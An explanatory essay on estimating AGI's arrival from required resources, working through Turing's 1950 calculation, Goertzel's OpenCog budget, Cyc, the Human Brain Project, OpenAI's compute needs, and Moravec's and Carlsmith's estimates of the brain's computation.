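# Estimating how much computation and engineering effort general AI would take

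## What a resource-based estimate says and what it assumes

A resource-based estimate is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, based on the resources it would take. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The forecaster guesses how much of some resource, such as money, skilled labour or computation, AGI needs, and then projects how much will be available each year. The forecast date is the year in which the supply reaches the requirement. The best-known early calculation of this sort dates from 1950. John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" five years later, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) recounts in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

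### Turing's calculation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for this, but he did give a rough estimate of the computer storage and programmers' time it would take.

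Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, or bits. Turing leaned towards the low end, and thought that most of this capacity held visual impressions and only a very small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking. He would therefore have been surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". That is 125 megabytes, or half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The computer then running at Manchester stored about 165,000 bits, but he thought 10^7 was practicable with the techniques of the day and expected engineers to manage the rest. He was not worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

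That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and from this he worked out that about sixty people, working steadily through the fifty years, might finish the job. Sixty people for fifty years is 3,000 person-years, a person-year being one person working for one year. The multiplication is easy to redo:

3,000 person-years × 365 days × 1,000 digits a day ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

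If Turing's digits are binary, the team fills the 10^9 bits of storage with a little to spare, but only by working every day of the year. At 250 working days a year, the same program takes 4,000 person-years, or eighty people working for fifty years. The estimate also assumes that the programmers write out the entire store by hand and without mistakes, because Turing added the condition that nothing went into the wastepaper basket.

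Turing had already named his date, so the fifty years were an input to this calculation. He solved for the number of workers, presumably to see whether the answer would be absurd. It was not, and Brooks calls 3,000 programmer-years tiny by the standards of many software systems.

Even so, Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed building a machine that learns instead. He thought an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, so one could write a child's program and teach it rather than write the adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Experimenters would not get the child program right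 at the first attempt, so they would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another.

The estimate of 3,000 person-years covers writing the whole program by hand, so it doesn't apply to the learning machine. Turing based his estimate for the teaching on human childhood, but he had no estimate of how many child machines would fail first. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a 1952 BBC radio discussion with Richard Braithwaite, Geoffrey Jefferson and Max Newman, he reported that his own machine had learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

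### The general form, and the premise underneath

The requirement, R, is the amount of a resource that AGI needs, and the supply, S(t), is the amount available in year t. The forecast is the first year in which S(t) is at least R. If AGI needs several resources, each has its own crossing year, and the forecast is the latest of these. Turing thought storage would arrive in time. Going from the 10^7 bits then practicable to 10^9 in fifty years takes only a doubling every seven and a half years. He saw labour as the bottleneck. McCarthy and his co-authors took much the same view in their 1955 proposal, which Brooks quotes. They wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

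These estimates give a date for AGI only if we assume that a method for turning the resource into AGI will exist by then. Turing's 3,000 person-years are enough to write a thousand million digits of program, provided the programmers already know which digits to write. His rate of a thousand digits a day came from writing programs he already understood, and nobody in 1950 understood how to write this one. The main dispute about such forecasts is whether anyone can estimate the resources needed to gain that knowledge.

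People hold stronger and weaker versions of the premise. A forecaster may believe that present methods will work and only need more scale, in which case she forecasts AGI in the crossing year. Or she may expect somebody to find the method eventually, in which case AGI arrives in the crossing year or the year of the discovery, whichever is later. An intermediate position is that plentiful resources make the discovery more likely because researchers can try more things. Supply and discovery are then no longer independent, and the forecaster has to explain how strongly supply affects discovery.

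Turing's forecast has now had a nearly fair test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games in which undergraduates and paid online participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. The study tested four systems, some of them both with and without a prompt to play a young, introverted, slang-using character. With that prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73 per cent of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent. The interrogators were therefore right 27 and 44 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent limit in Turing's forecast. (Brooks gives the standard as a 70 per cent chance of fooling a person, which is much stricter than what Turing wrote, though GPT-4.5 with the character prompt meets that too.) Without the character prompt, the interrogators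 were right 64 and 62 per cent of the time overall, which still meets Turing's standard, but the undergraduates were right more than 70 per cent of the time against both models.

So machines met the target by 2025 at the latest, about a quarter of a century after Turing's date, and they did it by learning rather than by having people write a thousand million digits by hand. The target was also lower than it sounds. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that Jones and Bergen included as a check, fooled people in 23 per cent of its games, only seven points short of Turing's target.

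### What kind of claim the number makes

A requirement R can be an amount that is sufficient for AGI or one that is necessary for it. If R is sufficient, AGI is possible once the supply reaches R, and perhaps earlier by a method that needs less. If R is necessary, AGI cannot come before then and may come long after. A working system shows only that the amount it uses is sufficient. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each fill about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, some 6,500 times Turing's allowance of 10^9. This shows that 6.5 × 10^12 bits are enough to play the game, but not that 10^9 are too few, since somebody may find a much more compact program.

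The same distinction applies to Brooks's comparison. By his rough estimate, researchers put a million person-years into AI between 1956 and 2018, more than three hundred times Turing's total, and in his view at the time they were not close to human-level intelligence. This is good evidence that 3,000 person-years of AI research, spent on whatever seems promising, would not be enough. But Turing estimated the work of writing a program, and most of the million person-years went into finding out what to write, so his figure could be accurate for the writing and still be useless as a forecast.

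A forecaster should also say whether R is a best guess or an upper bound. If R is an upper bound on a sufficient amount, the resource should no longer be what holds AGI back by the crossing year, but if R is a best guess, the chance of that is closer to even. Turing would have been surprised if more than 10^9 bits were needed, so that figure is near the upper end of what he thought plausible. His labour estimate takes all 10^9 as the length of the program, yet its other inputs (no rest days, no discarded work) are as favourable as they could be. The resulting 3,000 person-years is neither a bound nor a central estimate, and it's hard to say in which direction it errs. Any estimate that multiplies cautious inputs by hopeful ones can easily have this problem.

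A resource-based estimate is also conditional on someone providing the resources. The claim "if someone funds this project, it will succeed within ten years" may be right even if nobody funds the project and nothing is built. Turing's estimate, for example, assumed sixty programmers, and nobody hired them. To turn a conditional estimate into a forecast of what will happen, a forecaster has to multiply it by the chance that the condition holds. If a project would have an 80 per cent chance of success within ten years of starting, and there is a 25 per cent chance that anyone starts it now, the chance that this project delivers AGI in ten years is 20 per cent.

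The mathematician I. J. Good switched from a conditional forecast to an unconditional one within a few years. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, quotes him in 1959 as expecting a really useful artificial brain in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so between about 1972 and 1989, but only "if it is done during the next 100 years". Good thought that condition more likely than not. Taken strictly, the forecast is wrong if the machine arrives in, say, 2040, but doesn't apply if it arrives after 2059, because the condition wasn't met. In 1962 he dropped the condition, predicted 1978, and estimated the cost at 10^8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, plus or minus ten years.

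The estimate depends just as much on the target. In the 1952 discussion, Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the game with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying "at least 100 years, I should say." His 1950 forecast was fifty years, but he had not necessarily changed his mind, because that forecast was for an easier test, in which an average interrogator has five minutes and still guesses right up to 70 per cent of the time. AGI is harder still. In the games that Jones and Bergen ran, 61 per cent of the interrogators' conversations involved small talk and only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning, so a machine could win most of them without being able to do a person's job.

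### The units

Modern estimates mostly count arithmetic operations instead of Turing's bits. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Forecasters measure the total amount of computation in FLOP and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10^25. People often confuse the two units, partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for both.

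The difference matters because making an AI system and using it place different demands on computers. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers on a great many examples until it performs well. The total computation this takes, measured in FLOP, is called training compute. Running the finished model requires a certain speed, measured in FLOP/s. Imagine a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train and 10^12 FLOP to produce one word. Producing ten words a second would require only 10^13 FLOP/s, a small part of the chip above, and the computation used to train the model would be enough to produce a trillion words. An estimate of how fast the brain computes therefore bears directly on running an AGI, but by itself it can't show what developing one would take. Turing's budget made the same distinction, since the thousandfold advantage over nerve cells concerned running the program and the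 3,000 person-years concerned making it.

Forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the quantities are so large and uncertain. A requirement of 10^9 bits is two orders of magnitude more than 10^7 bits, and nearly four more than the Manchester machine's 165,000 bits. If the estimated requirement is off by a factor of ten, the forecast date may move by only a few years if the supply is growing fast, or by decades if it is growing slowly.

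Person-years treat people and time as interchangeable, a weakness that FLOP share to a lesser degree. Sixty people working for fifty years, 300 for ten and 3,000 for one all come to 3,000 person-years, but nobody would expect 3,000 programmers to finish Turing's program in one year, because some work has to wait for the results of other work.

Effective compute is an attempt to count physical computation and algorithmic progress together. Algorithmic progress means finding ways to get the same result with less computation, and effective compute multiplies the physical computation by that gain since some base year. Suppose a laboratory could use 10^24 FLOP for training in the base year and can use 10^25 now, and that better algorithms now reach any given result with a quarter of the computation. Its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, forty times the base-year figure, although its physical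 computation has grown only tenfold. The factor of four comes from results that people could already get in the base year with four times the computation. If the old methods could not have produced a result with any amount of computation, there is no base-year figure to compare against.

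## Estimates in money and person-years

Turing counted only one cost, the time of sixty programmers. Later planners have budgeted for AGI much as a company budgets for any large piece of software. They start from a design, divide it into parts, put some people on each part, multiply by what a person costs in a year, add equipment and premises, and multiply by the number of years. With n people at w dollars a year each, e dollars a year for everything else, and T years:

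cost = (n × w + e) × T

An experienced manager can estimate w and e fairly accurately, and n too if the design is sound. Unlike a payroll system, AGI has no design that anyone has yet seen work, and T depends on the design.

### A budget for thirty-three people

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an unusually explicit budget of this kind in 2010. He had just finished a 900-page book on a design called CogPrime, which he had been refining since about 1996 and which his team was building in an open-source system called OpenCog. He believed he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine" and that existing computers could run it. He lacked the money to pay a team, and he listed the people he wanted:

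| Part of the project | People |
|---|---|
| AI programming | 10 |
| Infrastructure, to run OpenCog efficiently on many machines | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| A virtual world for the system to act in | 5 |
| System administrator, two testers, project manager, head of documentation | 5 |
| Goertzel, his colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager | 3 |
| Total | 33 |

At an average of $130,000 each with overheads, these people would cost $4.29 million a year. Goertzel added hardware and an office and rounded up to $5 million a year. He guessed that the project would take five years, for a total of $25 million and 165 person-years. Staff account for about 86% of the budget, so he treated programmers as the scarce resource and computation as cheap, much as Turing had.

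Goertzel's estimate of the total cost depends heavily on where the work is done and how long it takes. He put it at $35 million in Silicon Valley, and at $10 million to $13 million with more of the work done outside the United States. He also said the job might take three years, or seven or eight, which at $5 million a year would cost $15 million to $40 million.

He expected $25 million to produce an "AGI toddler", not yet a human-level machine. The toddler would control a robot or a character in a virtual world and respond sensibly to instructions such as "Build me something surprising out of blocks." His team would then teach it, study it and build on it. He thought it might not take much longer to get from there to a machine that could do a scientist's work, but he didn't estimate the staff or money this would need, so under his plan human-level AGI would cost more than $25 million.

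The budget also includes no separate allowance for discoveries. Goertzel expected the team to meet several research problems, each about the size of a doctoral thesis, and trusted his experience to judge which were tractable. He had run a 45-person AGI research team at his company Webmind between 1998 and 2001. If it kept that size for three years, it put in 135 person-years, nearly as many as he was now asking for. By 2010 he reckoned that his later teams had implemented perhaps 40 per cent of the design, though he warned that, as with a brain, having 40 per cent of the parts would not provide 40 per cent of the function.

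Two years earlier he had given different figures in an online discussion. He thought human-level AGI was reasonably likely within three to ten years with adequate funding. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether his design was good enough, and he saw no need for anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project. With care and some luck, $1.5 million a year might bring "amazing results" in three years. The totals range from $4.5 million to $100 million, but they are for different things, since the larger sum would fund a test that the design might fail.

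Goertzel acknowledged that he had no proof the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind the dates. He thought it mattered more that the team knew what to do next. He would consider the work about equally worthwhile if it took five times as long as he estimated, but at ten times as long he would think seriously about switching to something else, such as brain scanning. This is a fair defence of the project, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a date. A factor of five turns five years into twenty-five, which would move the artificial toddler from 2015 to 2035. The case for the project also depends entirely on the design, and Goertzel saw that few funders would read 900 pages to judge it. He hoped to persuade them with a striking demonstration, which he needed their money to build.

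OpenCog's published roadmap listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019–2021. When a sceptic challenged this online, one of the developers put the chance at about 12 per cent. Another said that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and was unlikely to take more than twenty years with adequate funding. The sceptic answered that some AGI program had to be simple enough to write with existing tools, and that this team had to have the right idea of how to write it. He found the second condition especially improbable. OpenCog had not produced a human-level machine by the end of 2021. That counts against the roadmap, but only a little against the budget estimate, since in 2010 the project had enough money for only a handful of people for two years.

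### A target date of 2010

Ten years before Goertzel's budget, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a much more ambitious goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wanted to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the point at which minds smarter than ours take over technological progress. He planned to release an AI architecture as open-source software and let an industry grow up around it. The stages included a new programming language called Flare, several generations of the architecture and a self-optimising compiler, ending with "Transcendence". He estimated the cost of getting started and set a target date of 2010 if work began soon.

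Around the same time, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of doing it by 2005 if he were given $100 million a year. Over four or five years that is $400 million to $500 million, close to Good's 1962 guess, though the dollar had lost much of its value by then. Yudkowsky was careful to call such dates targets, not projections. A person can sensibly work towards a target that will probably slip.

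He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. The figure of a hundred million dollars a year had rested on little except his judgement, so his disavowal leaves it with little support, though it doesn't prove that the plan would have failed.

### Plans as conditional predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classifies forecasts like these as plans, meaning predictions that anyone who carries out a certain project will reach a certain goal. Nobody gave Yudkowsky a hundred million dollars a year, so his claim about 2005 was never tested and now can't be. An unfunded plan can stay plausible for decades because nobody tries it. Evidence about how good such plans are has to come from the ones that received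 funding.

The earliest of these estimates is the 1955 proposal by McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. Ten people would work for two months, less than two person-years, on getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposers expected a significant advance on at least one of these. The meeting took place in 1956, and all the problems proved far harder than they had thought. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless rate the proposal highly as a prediction. Its writers knew as much about computers as anyone alive, they divided the problem sensibly, and a careful reader in 1955 would have had good reason to trust them.

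To explain such failures, Armstrong and colleagues separate "grind" from "insight". Grind is work in which effort reliably brings the goal closer, and people can predict fairly well how much of it a project needs, provided they aren't involved in the project. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet, and there is no good way to schedule that. Any budget in person-years treats the whole job as grind. Goertzel's budget does so despite the thesis-sized problems, and he was involved in the project he was estimating.

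### Cyc

The longest test of such a plan is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. He thought AI programs were brittle because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that nobody can be in two places at once. He proposed to have people write all of this knowledge down. According to the press profile *It Was Just Barely Doable*, he estimated in 1983, after talking to Marvin Minsky and Alan Kay, that this would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and he gave himself a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success.

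Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, explain how they estimated the labour. A one-volume desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. They assumed that one person could translate a paragraph a day into Cyc's formal language, a rate they called conservative, and arrived at about 150 person-years. That implies 200 working days a year:

30,000 paragraphs ÷ (1 paragraph a day × 200 days a year) = 150 person-years

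The researchers would first encode about 400 articles themselves, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Then, from 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would enter the rest, mostly by copying and editing existing entries. To enter the alloy Britannia metal, for example, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change what was different. Thirty people working for five years would make up the 150 person-years.

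Later accounts put the original estimate at either 200 or 350 person-years. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues estimated only 150 person-years, for data entry alone. That figure excluded their own work on the first articles and on half of the common sense, which they expected to go much more slowly, so either of the larger totals is possible.

The estimate assumed that later articles would need little new common sense. An encyclopedia article leaves most of the knowledge it relies on unstated. The team first tried a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel, and found about ten unstated facts behind it, such as that industry only runs a process if the products are worth more than the materials. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense "frames", each holding Cyc's information about one concept. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall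 to about one new frame for every ten articles, or 3,000 frames for 30,000 articles. If the rate had stayed at two dozen per article, nobody could have kept up a pace of one paragraph a day, and the 30,000 articles would have needed 720,000 frames.

The other assumption was that AI researchers already "understood enough about representation and inference to tackle this project", and that no one had yet put in the work. Lenat and colleagues called this hypothesis both humble and brash. They said they might fail in some ways but would learn something about building large programs. For each milestone, they wrote down what they would do if they missed it. For instance, if they could not represent one article of every type within a few years, they would rethink the whole project. But if they were nowhere near finishing the encyclopedia after ten years, the first remedy they suggested was adding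 more people.

Ten years later, Lenat (1995) reported in a second article called *CYC* that the project had used a person-century of effort, still less than the first estimate, and that people had entered about a million common-sense axioms by hand. Lenat had originally thought a million rules would be enough to capture common sense, as the interviewer reminded him in WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), but by then he had raised the figure. In a Nautilus article excerpted as *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, David Auerbach reports that Cyc had 5 million assertions after more than 25 years, and that Lenat now thought it would need 100 million to reason as a person does. Auerbach blames the exceptions. For example, the rule that cats have four legs needs another rule for injured cats, and so on.

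*Cyc*, an essay that Yuxi Liu calls an obituary, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The project took thirteen times the labour estimated in 1985 and twice the time Lenat allowed in 1983. But the rate of work did not fall. The first million axioms took about a hundred person-years, or 10,000 per person-year, and the full 30 million averaged 15,000 per person-year. This comparison is rough because the counts come from different dates and may not all cover the same things. At 15,000 rules per person-year, 100 million rules would take about 6,700 person-years and, at $100,000 per person-year, cost about $670 million.

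Lenat could predict roughly how fast people would write rules, but not how many rules Cyc would need or whether any number would be enough. In a passage reprinted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Liu writes that Lenat expected Cyc to start learning for itself, by reading and running experiments, once people had entered enough knowledge by hand. Lenat predicted this repeatedly, but it never happened.

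Cyc produced some useful software. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version for banks that flagged possible insider dealing. It inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had sat at neighbouring desks years earlier. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, claim that Cyc reasons in real time in a very expressive logic and can show every step. They also argue that a trustworthy general AI will need to combine this with language models, so by then Lenat no longer presented hand-written knowledge as enough. Outsiders have found it hard to check how far Cyc got. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says the extent of Cyc's knowledge base is hard to judge because it is proprietary.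 Wolfram, who calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), never managed to use it.

### What a funded failure shows

A failure like this should lower our confidence in the design, and a small calculation shows by how much. Imagine an observer in 1983 who gives Lenat's design a 20 per cent chance of working with any amount of effort. If it can work at all, she thinks, there is a 75 per cent chance that it will do so within the budget. Together these give a 15 per cent chance of success, in the middle of Lenat's own range. If the budget runs out and there is no success, she should put the chance that the design works at

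(0.20 × 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.15) ≈ 6 per cent

Suppose the project spends thirteen times the budget without success, and she had thought that much effort would be enough in 95 per cent of the cases where the design works. Her probability that the design works then falls from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. It would have stayed at 20 per cent if nobody had funded the project.

A planner who resists this conclusion by saying that the budget was always too small is admitting that it was never an estimate of what the project needed. If the observer had given a workable design only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within the budget, the failure would lower her probability that the design is workable from 20 per cent to about 18. Planners should say before they spend the money whether the budget is a real estimate, because if it is, missing it counts against the design.

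The result also applies only to the design that the project tried. We can learn a good deal from Cyc's 2,000 person-years about the effort of writing common sense by hand, but very little about how much effort it would take to build a machine that learns.

### The Human Brain Project

Armstrong and colleagues name copying the brain as one route to AI whose advocates make a convincing case that hard work alone would be enough. Researchers would scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer, which might work even if nobody understood how the brain thinks. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, planned a related approach that wouldn't need a complete scan of anyone's brain. He would work out general rules for how neurons of each type behave and connect, then generate the simulated brain from those rules. At the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that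 scientists could build a human brain within ten years.

Four years later, in October 2013, the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram among its leaders and plans to spend about a billion euros over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. Markram lost his leading role the following year, and the project shifted to brain atlases, shared data and computing services for researchers. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed maps of the brain and a digital research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain. In 2015 Markram's group in Lausanne had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex; a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

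Markram was clearly wrong about the date. His project was a weaker test of its plan than Cyc was, because the funders provided less than they had announced and the project changed its goal after two years. His defenders can say that nobody ever ran the ten-year programme he had in mind. But many of the critics in 2014 thought that neuroscientists knew too little about the brain to simulate a whole one, a problem that more money would not have solved directly.

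### OpenAI's billions

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with a billion dollars in announced pledges. In March 2024, during a lawsuit with its co-founder Elon Musk, the company published some of its early emails and its own account of those years. By that account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computation and began to calculate how much. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. In a December 2018 email, Musk also put the need at billions a year and told them that even several hundred million would not be enough.

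Even two billion dollars a year is four hundred times Goertzel's five million. A small part of the gap arises because Goertzel was budgeting only for a toddler-level AI. Most of it comes from the cost of computers, which he could fit, along with the office, into about $700,000 a year. Goertzel thought his sum would probably be enough given his particular design, while OpenAI's leaders thought theirs was necessary whatever the details of the design.

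OpenAI's leaders also had an interest in a large estimate, because it was their main reason for adding a profit-making company in 2019. They published the history to defend that decision in court, which is a reason for some caution, though the emails date from before the lawsuit and Musk, their opponent in it, had named the same order of magnitude himself. Investors did come forward, starting with Microsoft, which invested a billion dollars in 2019. But OpenAI's leaders arrived at billions by estimating how much computation AGI might need, so their dollar figure can be no more reliable than that estimate.

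## How much computation the human brain performs

The human brain is the only thing known to do all the work that AGI is supposed to do, so it is a natural basis for estimating how much computation AGI would require. The roboticist Hans Moravec spent about thirty years revising his estimates of how many operations per second a computer would need to match it.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when John McCarthy was his adviser. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions, and his laboratory's machine, which ran about a million instructions a second, was far too slow. He compared the switching operations in a brain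 with those in a circuit and concluded that the brain did the equivalent of about 10^12 instructions a second, a million times more than the machine. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years. Later in the decade, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought it would take ten years.

For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he found a better method. The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does some processing of its own before it sends signals to the rest of the brain. Biologists understand it unusually well, and engineers had written robot-vision programs that do much the same job, so he could ask how fast a computer must be to replace it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the steps. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina,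 and each reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second

He then scaled this up to the whole brain. In 1988 he scaled by the number of neurons, using a factor of about 10,000, and got 10^13 operations a second. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead. A human brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, which gives 10^14 operations a second.

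In 1988 Hans Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Ten years later his estimate of the computation needed to match the brain was ten times higher, but he still expected home computers to reach it before 2030, because the price of computation had fallen faster than he had projected. He considered the cheaper machine more important because he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million computer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available.

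A strength of the retina half of this estimate is that it starts from what the tissue does. One reader objected that tiny protein tubes inside each neuron might also compute. Moravec answered that the vision program already does the retina's job, so the estimate covers any computation inside the cells, unless the retina produces results that nobody suspects.

Moravec's scaling from the retina to the whole brain is the much weaker step in his estimate. His 1998 article gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by that ratio of a thousand would give 10^12, a hundredth of the figure he got from volume. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* calls the step from a small piece of nerve tissue to a whole brain "a risky extrapolation". Moravec preferred volume because, he argued, one large neuron uses about as much of the body's resources as two small ones, so evolution should get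 the most computation out of each cubic centimetre, however many cells it uses.

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998) contains readers' objections and Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly standardised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, so the retina may be a poor guide to the cortex. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said this could make his estimate too high or too low. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into most nerve tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin and transparent. Alternatively, the rest of the brain may have evolved denser arrangements because it is free of that constraint.

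Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second to do the same, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as it could be, and took this as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency. A third or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible, and would have supported an estimate of 10^13 or 10^15 equally well.

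### Counting spikes

Joseph Carlsmith revisited the question for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), after consulting more than thirty experts. He trained in philosophy and is frank about how unsettled the science is. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task the brain can do, and leaves open how much lower the minimum might be.

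He considers four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
- The functional method is Moravec's. It takes a part whose job computers can already do, and scales up.
- The limit method starts from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 such erasures a second.
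- The communication method compares how much information moves around inside a brain and inside a computer, then assumes that the two have the same ratio of communication to computation. One estimate of this kind gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't vet it.

He relies mostly on the mechanistic method, which gives him a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The core of it is a count of signals. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The computation is then the number of synapses, times the spikes that reach each one per second, times the FLOP it takes to work out the effect of one spike:

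| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The number of synapses is uncertain because they are hard to count, but most estimates fall within this range. The average firing rate is lower than many people assume. Some older estimates used 100 spikes a second, which active neurons can reach, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all its neurons to average that rate. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The assumed rate greatly affects some estimates. Sandberg, in his comment on Moravec, multiplied 10^14 connections between groups of cortical neurons by 100 spikes a second and got 10^16. At one spike a second, he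 would have got 10^14, the same as Moravec.

The last factor contributes two of the four orders of magnitude and is the hardest to estimate. On the simplest view, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. That takes one addition, which can be low-precision because synapses seem to store only a few bits each. On a more complicated view, exactly how the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds also matters. One researcher put this at 40 FLOP per spike, and Carlsmith allows 100 to cover things he may have missed. Better instruments could settle the first two factors, but the third depends on which details the brain uses for thinking, and neuroscientists don't know that.

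The rest of the mechanistic estimate is uncertain for the same reason. It covers the computation that determines when each neuron fires, which researchers model at very different levels of detail. Multiplying the FLOP/s per neuron that Carlsmith quotes by 10^11 neurons gives roughly 5 × 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for simple models that add up inputs until they reach a threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, would need about 10^17 FLOP/s. Some recent artificial networks trained to imitate single neurons would need between 10^18 and 10^21. But a network can use far more computation than the cell it imitates, and Carlsmith treats the high estimates from networks that imitate retinal neurons as weak evidence.

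Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain can rise almost without limit as the simulation includes more physical detail. Henry Markram, whose Human Brain Project never delivered its simulated brain, has estimated that a molecule-by-molecule simulation in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. AGI probably doesn't require simulating every molecule in the brain, just as a spreadsheet program doesn't require simulating every electron in the computer it was first written on.

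Overall, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent. He admits that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

### Today's chips

In 2020, Carlsmith cited a $10,000 chip that ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s and a Japanese supercomputer, Fugaku, that ran at about 4 × 10^17. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists a single chip of NVIDIA's new Rubin generation at 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, the precision that Carlsmith guessed would be adequate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives a similar figure, about 1.6 × 10^16. By Wccftech's figure, one chip is about seventeen times as fast as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and six together exceed the top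 of his main range.

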